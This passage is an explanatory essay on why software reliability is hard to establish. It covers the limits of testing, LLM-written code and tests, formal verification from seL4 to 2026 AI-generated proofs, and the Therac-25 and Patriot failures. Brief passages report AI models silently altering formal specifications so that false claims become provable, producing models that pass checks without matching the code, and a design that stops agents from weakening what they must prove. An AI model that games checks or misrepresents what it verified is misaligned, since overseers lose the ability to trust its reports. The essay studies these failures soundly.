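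Mistaken geometry is only one reason versions fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier research that also attributed shared failures to common readings of ambiguous specifications, similar design strategies and common practices. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) describe a "popularity trap", in which language models often produce the same wrong program, which then wins the vote. They counter this by changing how they choose among the candidates, and their method reached up to 95 per cent of what their group of models could theoretically achieve.

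Better models will make fewer mistakes, but different models may share more of the mistakes that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. That finding is based partly on multiple-choice questions, so it may not fully apply to code.

An alternative to voting is to pick the best program. None of the 11 programs admitted from OpenAI's Codex failed in the million cases, so a group of three of them would have done no better than any one. But a buyer would have had to know that beforehand, and could not have learned it from the 200-case acceptance test, because all 48 programs passed it.

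### A billion hours without a failure

How long software must be tested depends on how reliable it has to be. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures of critical airliner systems to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than one per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

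They then ask what an observer can conclude from a test without failures. Suppose that the observer starts with no opinion about the software, that it fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a million of another billion. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion of them, which takes about 114,000 years. Somebody with good prior reasons for confidence needs less testing, but most of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

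Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, identify the same obstacle with a different argument. They consider a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would be too little evidence to tell a good system from one ten times worse.

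Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the wait enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

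When a system runs several versions of a program and votes on their outputs, its reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run, a rate that testing could establish. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together and cause a system failure is about one in 100 million in any hour. If they don't, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

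Testers would therefore have to demonstrate independence, and that takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures would then be far more frequent than if the versions failed independently, but a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal one. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when the versions fail often enough to observe, but they cannot establish it for software that almost never fails.

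Some software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone exchanges, which the Stanford draft had cited against Parnas, reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this from years of using many copies, and it is difficult to know that software is so reliable before its first flight. Mathematical proof can also give confidence, but it has limits too.

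Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complain that some people had misused the argument to defend the existing rules for certifying aircraft software. Those people reasoned that since nobody can demonstrate one failure per billion hours, it is reasonable to require good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that there is little hard evidence of how much those practices achieve. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

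Cheap, fast computers have moved that limit, because they can simulate far more hours of operation than anybody could have run in 1993. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the main doubts are then about the simulated environment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. AI-written tests make the oracle a practical problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which human programmers' errors were widely spread, while errors in checks written by language models were tightly clustered, and the tests repeated the mistakes of the model that generated them. If a model that confuses the two circles writes both the program and the expected answers, the program will pass with the mistake still in it, however many hours are simulated.

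## What a proof of correctness covers: verified software from seL4 to 2026

Testing only samples a program's inputs. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test shows that a bug exists, while a mathematical proof makes a claim about every case. A proof is therefore much stronger than a test but also more fragile, because one mistake in the definitions it relies on can invalidate the whole claim.

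### From a specification to a checked proof

Suppose a programmer writes a function that removes the minus sign from a number. The specification is that for every input x, the result is either x or −x and is never negative. The function returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the result is x, which isn't negative. If x is below zero, the result is −x, which is positive.

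This proof treats x as an ordinary whole number. But a computer that stores x in eight bits can hold only values from −128 to 127. For −128, the correct result is 128, which doesn't fit, and on most machines the result wraps around to −128. The second case is therefore false for that one input. A proof based on a model of eight-bit arithmetic would have failed there, and the programmer would have had to change the program or add the assumption that nobody enters −128.

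A proof of correctness thus needs a specification S, a program P and a model M of the machine. It shows that

M, P ⊢ S

or that S follows from M and P. This is the first of Easterbrook's four checks. The Zave-Jackson condition, K, S ⊢ R, which connects the specification to the requirement, needs an argument of its own.

Proofs about real programs have far too many steps for people to check reliably by eye, so researchers write them in proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. A small trusted program, the checker, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, regardless of who found the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce and they have to try again. But the checker only checks the proof against S, not whether S was the right thing to prove.

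### seL4 and its list of assumptions

The kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices every other program may use. A fault there can let an attacker who controls one program take over the whole machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, or microkernel, that researchers in Sydney designed so that it could be proved correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that its C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a property called functional correctness. As far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

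The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the verification effort at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems counts about 25 for the whole project, including design, documentation and programming.

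The researchers stated alongside their 2009 proof that it assumed the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. A compiler translates C into machine instructions, so a faulty one can turn correct C into an incorrect program. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler with a tool that automatically verifies the compiled kernel, provided the compiler has optimised it only moderately. seL4's website still lists places where faults may remain, such as the boot code, the handwritten assembly and the cache-management code. People have reviewed these parts by hand.

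The team also still tests the kernel, partly to check the code that the proof assumes is correct. But seL4's page on its proofs cites good evidence that verification works where it applies. The evidence comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose faults in compilers. By early 2011, its developers had found wrongly translated code in every compiler they tested except a development version of CompCert, which has a correctness proof. They found none there despite about six years of processor time spent looking.

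Some later proofs deal with the specification itself. A kernel's specification is long and technical, and a reader could easily miss a rule that lets one program overwrite another's memory. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that seL4 enforces access control, so that programs can change only what they have permission to change. The proof compares the specification with a shorter statement that is closer to what the system's owner wants. Another proof shows that seL4 limits how information can flow between programs, although it does not cover what one program can learn by timing another.

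### A drone and a helicopter under attack

Most of the software on a military vehicle is too large or too old for its owners to verify in full. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which investigated how much protection a partial proof could give. Its aircraft included a small quadcopter drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional attackers took control of the original drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software, and the attackers could not break in again, even with access to the source code.

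The engineers installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and confined unverified software to separate compartments. One compartment handled the camera and ran Linux, an operating system with no proof of correctness. The attackers were given full control of that compartment at the start. They could crash it, but they could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

The kernel proof covered the isolation between the compartments. For much of the drone's new flight software, the engineers relied on programming languages that rule out common memory errors, which is a weaker guarantee than functional correctness. Nobody proved that Linux was free of faults or that the autopilot flew well, and the proofs did not cover radio jamming or false GPS signals.

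The attackers' failure is also only a test result from one team with limited time. It is persuasive because the proof gives a reason to expect that other teams would also fail if they used software to attack the isolation between components. But the objective was only to stop outsiders from taking over the aircraft. A helicopter that securely carried out a mistaken order from its rightful operator would have met that objective.

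### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen where a proof's coverage ends. It examined three other verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all of which had machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late or in the wrong order and any computer can fail at any moment.

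Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs through code review and testing, some of which crashed servers or caused wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

The bugs in the connecting layer resemble the failure at Warsaw, because the proofs relied on assumptions about the software's surroundings that did not always hold. For instance, a proof may depend on the network delivering each message only once. If the network delivers a message twice and the connecting code lets both copies through, the verified part can go wrong even though its proof is valid.

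Faults in a specification are harder to notice. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little. For example, it may not ensure that a request takes effect at most once. If a customer sends a payment, gets no answer and sends it again, a server that pays twice would still meet a specification that lacks this guarantee.

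The study is good evidence both for verification and for testing verified systems. Proofs seem to have removed bugs from the most difficult part of the code, where ordinary distributed systems have many. The remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of what the proofs assumed, so testers knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

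### Proofs for 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that many other programs reuse, for example to read images or compress files. All 123 were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, meaning it runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library.

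Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it. The property, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is an attempt to use memory that the program should not use, and attackers often exploit such errors. An assertion is a check a programmer writes into the code, such as "this total is never negative".

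The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, compared with 31 digits for the number of states in Parnas's example of a program too large to test exhaustively.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. (Keles gives a total of a billion lines.) Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch the code, the proof covers only the repaired version.

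Each condition in the proofs leaves something out:

| Condition | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|
| One of 239 test programs | Parts of the library that no test program calls |
| Input under 64 MB | Larger files |
| A single thread | Programs that do several things at once |
| A statically linked program | Programs that load shared code when they start |
| Machine code for RISC-V chips | The same library compiled for another kind of chip |
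| A model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | A real system that behaves differently from the model, including faulty hardware |

Other work is already extending such proofs to other chips. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof that covers the whole run of a compiled Linux program on x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

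The property itself, "does not crash", is a more serious limit. It suits almost any program, so Anthropic could apply it to 123 libraries without working out what each was for. Smith's factoring program, which answers 1 and 14 when given 14, would pass because it never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with mistakes of this kind, which break the implicit rules of how a program should work and rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. Assertions catch some of these logic bugs, but only where a programmer has written the rule down.

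Where a fuller specification already existed, Claude could use that instead. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To test whether that description matched the Python people actually use, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

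### Signal, from messages to machine code

Google DeepMind chose to verify Signal, a messaging app whose purpose people had already stated with unusual care. Its protocol is meant to keep messages private, even from whoever runs the servers. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove several of the protocol's security properties in compiled code. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become secure again after keys are stolen.

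The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, based on roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the chip's instructions. One agent drafted the specifications under human guidance. Others then searched for proofs, which the system accepted only if Lean's checker confirmed them against the approved specification. This kept the agents from making a proof easier by changing what they had to prove.

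The proof again covered less than the headline suggested. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it applied to a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. Still, the properties proved are much closer to an objective than "does not crash". A user who wants private conversations can recognise forward secrecy as part of that privacy.

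The 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions matter more than the 6.5 million lines of proof, because the checker verifies the proof but people have to trust the rest. Those 26,000 lines are about three times as long as all of seL4's C code. The description of the chip can be reused for other programs, so reviewers don't have to start from scratch each time.

### When a model writes the specification

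AI coding is the main reason for the new interest in verification (Gavran, 2026, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*). Programmers understand less of their code when agents write it, and the agents also make proofs quicker to produce. It is tempting to let the agents write the specifications too.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several measurements of how well this works. They work for a company that sells verification, but most of the figures come from academic studies. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of these translations, 89.5 per cent compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. So nearly a third of those that compiled had a different meaning from the original.

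An example in *FaithformBench* shows how a translation error can make a false claim provable. A model received the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the claim into Lean but added the condition that x must be a natural number, such as 0, 1 or 2. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became a valid theorem. *FaithformBench* found silent corrections of this kind in every specially trained translation model it tested. The models best at translating true statements made them most.

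The same thing could happen with software. A specification that begins "if the aircraft is on the runway and its altitude is above 10,000 metres" permits any behaviour, and the checker would accept a proof that a program meets it. People would probably notice this contradiction, but one spread over hundreds of lines would be harder to spot.

Language models also make mistakes when they describe existing code. In the SysMoBench benchmark, they had to write formal models of real distributed systems. Their answers scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. When asked to model etcd, a widely used data store, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a research paper on the protocol that etcd uses. Its answer passed every check, although it had little to do with etcd itself.

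Having a second model review the specification helps but is not enough. In a study of specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, models wrote specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

These figures date from 2026, and newer models will probably do better. People also write wrong specifications, including the three that Fonseca and colleagues found. But the tasks were in some ways easier than specifying a safety-critical system, because a mathematical statement already has an exact meaning and a model of existing code can be compared with that code. A commander's order or a government's wish for a missile shield has neither advantage, so error rates in turning these into specifications could well be higher, and would be harder to measure.

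Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model mechanically, by rules that engineers can verify once and reuse. Failing that, engineers can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, as the researchers did with Python. Both methods connect the model to the code, but a person still has to read the specification or try out its consequences to check that it matches what somebody wanted.

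### The objections of 1985

Parnas had seen proofs only of programs well under 500 lines. The 2009 proof of seL4 covered a program more than fifteen times that size, though it took more effort than most projects could spare. By 2026, models were producing far longer proofs within weeks, so length alone is no longer a good reason to think that a program cannot be verified. Claude still could not prove every program it attempted, and the library proofs cover only one thread on one machine, whereas SDI's software would have run on many computers under attack.

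Nobody is going to read 180 million lines of Rocq, but the checker makes that unnecessary by checking them mechanically. This also addresses an objection from the late 1970s, when the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because their colleagues read it, and that nobody would read proofs about programs.

Smith's objection is still valid. A checked proof establishes what Smith called relative consistency, though far more securely than was possible in 1985 and across a wider gap between code and specification. For Signal, the proof now extends from machine instructions up to a statement about who can read a message. People then have to judge only whether that statement expresses what they want, which is much easier than judging the code. This works well for privacy because cryptographers have spent decades studying what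 attackers might do and how to define protection against them. Missile defence has no comparable definition of a warhead that the enemy cannot make obsolete.

Proofs that take little effort may still improve specifications indirectly. Parnas's team on the Navy project often could not settle a requirement until it could try out the system. An engineer who can quickly get an attempted proof can ask whether the specification permits a payment to go through twice, or thrust reversers to stay locked on a wet runway. The engineer still has to think of the question, but can then change the specification if the answer is yes.

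Somebody also has to keep checking, after the system enters service, that people use it within its assumptions. In the lecture *Verification and seL4* (2021), Heiser, a leader of the seL4 project, includes justifying this in assurance, under maintenance. Airbus could have proved the A320's braking code correct down to the machine instructions, and Lufthansa could still have raised its approach speeds afterwards without any change to the code.

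## Old code in new conditions: the Therac-25 and the Patriot at Dhahran

Engineers have good reasons to reuse code, since years of use have already exposed many of its faults and a new program would bring new ones. But a good record is evidence only about the machines, users and conditions that produced it. A defect that did no harm there can kill people once engineers move the code to a new machine or operators use the old machine differently. This happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It happened again in 1991 at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Patriot air-defence battery did not fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

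### The interlocks that AECL left out

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons, which can directly treat a tumour near the skin. For a deeper tumour, the machine places a tungsten target in the beam to produce X-rays, along with a "flattener" that evens them out. The flattener weakens the beam so much that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the electron current, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The machine must therefore never fire the X-ray current while the target and flattener are out of the beam.

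Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built two such accelerators, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French partner in the 1970s. A minicomputer made them more convenient to use, but the hardware could work without it. The Therac-20 also had its own circuits for monitoring the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state.

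AECL designed the next model, the Therac-25, around the computer. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the company decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection and relied more on software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code and borrowing Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until the same bug turned up in both machines.

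On the Therac-20, the code was safe under the domain assumption that the hardware would block any dangerous beam the program set up. Nobody needed to write that assumption down. When AECL left this hardware protection out of the Therac-25, the assumption became false even for code it had reused unchanged.

The company's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have revealed the problem, because it left out programming errors, which the analysts assumed extensive testing had reduced. They considered only computer faults caused by hardware or random disturbances. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason for the figure.

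AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Six patients received overdoses:

| Date | Place | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL blamed a microswitch; a US official later suspected a counter overflow |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Fast editing of the prescription |
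| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Fast editing of the prescription |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Counter overflow |

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. She and Turner relied on lawsuits, correspondence and documents from regulators, and could learn nothing about the programmer's background. Their explanations of the two software faults come largely from the manufacturer.

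### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was experienced and typed quickly. On 21 March 1986, while entering a prescription for electron treatment, she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The screen showed "beam ready", so she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

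A sheet on the side of the machine identified the error only as "dose input 2". The display showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of the 202 the operator had requested. The machine often paused for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again.

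His prescribed dose was 180 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months after the overdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through her keystrokes with her until Malfunction 54 came back. It appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

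The fault was a race condition, which means that the outcome depended on the order in which several tasks happened to act. The Therac-25's program ran its tasks side by side, and they communicated through shared variables, stored values that more than one task could read or change. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence roughly as follows, though they warn that the manufacturer's description leaves some questions open:

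1. The operator types "x". The set-up task reads this as X-ray, loads the settings for an X-ray beam and begins adjusting the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
2. The operator reaches the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task marks the prescription as complete. She then notices her mistake, goes back and changes "x" to "e".
3. While it waits for the magnets, the set-up task runs a short delay routine several times. This routine looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, but it switches the flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore misses any edit made during the later runs.
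4. Another task reads the corrected value and moves the machine's turntable to the position for electrons, which leaves the target and flattener out of the beam.
5. The set-up task finds the prescription marked as complete and moves on without reading the treatment mode again.
6. The operator starts the beam, which has the current for X-rays but no target or flattener in its path.

The screen showed the correct prescription throughout. The program apparently had no check that compared the beam settings with the position of the turntable.

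The machine at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. The operator had become faster with practice during that time, and AECL had made editing easier by letting operators confirm an entry with the return key. Both changes made it more likely that an operator would finish a correction within eight seconds, though neither would normally look like a new hazard.

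### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same bug. His centre used one to teach students. Whenever a new class started, fuses and circuit breakers shut the machine down as often as three times a week, and then the trouble might disappear for months. Borger found that the students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and the cause was the same bug that had killed two patients in Texas.

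The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 had the same mistake in their code, but only the Therac-20 had the hardware to contain it. Its independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The comparison is unusually direct evidence of how much a program's surroundings matter.

Borger's fuses also show how reuse can mislead. The Therac-20's routines had been failing regularly, but the hardware turned each failure into a blown fuse that nobody connected with the software, so the machine's good safety record made the routines look reliable. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which predicts future reliability from hours of running without a failure, applies only if the conditions stay the same and somebody recognises the failures. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They think rewriting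 a program cleanly may often be safer than reusing it.

### Every 256th pass

The last overdose had a different cause. The Therac-25's turntable had a third position, the field-light position, in which a mirror replaced the treatment equipment so the operator could line up the patient. The program had to make sure the turntable had left this position before the beam came on.

While the operator was setting up, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a shared variable, Class3, on each pass. Another routine then read Class3, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the value was not zero.

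The programmer presumably expected that a number that only increased would never return to zero. But Class3 occupied one byte, or eight bits, so it could not exceed 255. In binary, adding 1 to 255 (11111111) gives 100000000, and because the ninth digit does not fit, the byte holds eight zeros. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

On 17 January 1987 in Yakima, the operator pressed the "set" button just as the variable Class3 returned to zero. The turntable was still in the field-light position, and the Therac-25 fired a concentrated electron beam at full energy. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads in total, according to the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. The patient died in April from complications of the overdose.

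If the operator pressed the button at a random moment, the chance of hitting the dangerous pass was about 1 in 256. A tester who pressed it 100 times would have missed the fault about two times in three. Leveson and Turner explain that the repaired program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

An official at the US Food and Drug Administration thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose in July 1985. At the time, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the switch arrangement and told customers that this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns that December, the hospital's staff considered many causes and even X-rayed her heating pad, but they did not suspect an overdose, partly because of the improvement AECL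 had claimed.

Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks on 8 November 1985, before four of the six overdoses. The company instead kept repairing individual faults, and didn't add hardware protection against software errors until a wider redesign that followed a recall in 1987. Interlocks would have been the better first step, because they can stop a dangerous beam even when nobody knows which bug produced it.

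### Tenths of a second

The Patriot's programmers also wrote their software for conditions that later changed. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a system designed to protect Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles per hour). Each battery was supposed to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about Mach 5 (3,750 miles per hour). It kept the batteries in permanent positions around airfields, ports and cities and left them switched on for days.

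When the Patriot's radar picked up something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object should appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that region, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it. If not, the system treated the first detection as a false alarm.

The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 goes on forever, as one third does in decimal:

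0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011…

The computer's registers, in which it held numbers during calculations, had only 24 bits. That left 23 digits after the point:

0.00011001100110011001100

The missing digits add up to about 0.00000009537. Each tick of the clock therefore made the calculated time too short by that many seconds, an error of about one part in a million. After 100 hours it had grown as follows:

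100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

GAO reports that the timing error of a third of a second shifted the range gate by 687 metres. That figure implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, whereas Mach 5 as GAO defines it would give a shift of about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the Patriot to track the missile. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, and Israeli measurements had shown a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Because the error grew in proportion to running time, the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. By 100 hours it was 250 per cent.

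### The error that should have cancelled

The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. Predicting a missile's position requires the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. If both pulse times are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes almost all the error. For two pulses a second apart, an error of one part in a million would misplace a Scud by less than two millimetres.

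Skeel inquired further and found that the program no longer converted the two clock times in the same way. The original software was in assembly language and about 20 years old. When the Army adapted it for fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. It was needed in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. Some calculations therefore subtracted a time converted by the old, less accurate method from one converted by the new subroutine.

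Suppose that the first pulse comes exactly 100 hours after the system starts and the second comes one second later. The possible combinations, in seconds, are:

| Conversion | Second pulse | First pulse | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 360,000.6567 | 359,999.6567 | 1.0000 |
| New for both | 360,001.0000 | 360,000.0000 | 1.0000 |
| New for the second pulse only | 360,001.0000 | 359,999.6567 | 1.3433 |

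Both the old program and a fully updated one would have measured the interval correctly. Only the partly updated program got it wrong.

Skeel does not say whom he asked, but his account solves a problem that GAO's leaves open, and MacKenzie accepts it. In his account, the limited register was a weakness from the beginning but did little harm as long as the program made the same error everywhere. The programmers who improved the conversion probably did not know that other parts of the code depended on this consistency. Either using a more precise computer or keeping the old conversion throughout would have prevented the failure.

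In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) considers a question raised by the engineer Martyn Thomas about why the program used the time since start-up at all. A clock that restarted with each radar scan would have worked just as well, and its values would never have grown large enough to cause a significant error. Ladkin concludes that either a suitable measure of time or a suitable way of storing it would have prevented the error.

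He also notices that GAO never mentions a written limit on running time in the system's requirements. Tel Aviv University's *Software Horror Stories* repeats a newsletter item that the specification called for 14 hours of continuous operation. The item is a second-hand summary, and some of its other figures differ from GAO's. But if it is right, a test against the specification would probably have found nothing wrong, because the shift after 14 hours would have been only about 35 per cent.

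### "Very long run times"

The Army knew about the shift two weeks before the attack. Its Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data on 11 February 1991. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly.

Officials in Huntsville confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They did not use the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it stopped tracking Scuds, although the calculation was simple. If the shift was 20 per cent after eight hours, it would reach 50 per cent, enough to lose the target, after 20 hours.

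On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and telling them that new software was on its way. The office did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". Officials later said they had not thought more detailed guidance was necessary, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

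Switching a Patriot off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Instructing crews to do this every eight hours would have limited the shift to 20 per cent without new software. But even a minute without radar is a risk for crews expecting missiles, and a vague warning gave them little reason to take it.

According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), the cassettes with the new software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. They did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after a Scud hit a barracks there, killing 28 soldiers and injuring 98. When the Scud hit, Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew had last restarted it on about the day of the warning or earlier. A unit further forward had tracked the Scud, so the crew expected it, but it did not appear on their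 screens.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the failure to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who developed its software. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. GAO's chronology supports the first point better than the second. The people who assumed short running times and left the number of hours out of the warning message worked for the Army, and they could have asked its Patriot crews how long they kept the systems on.

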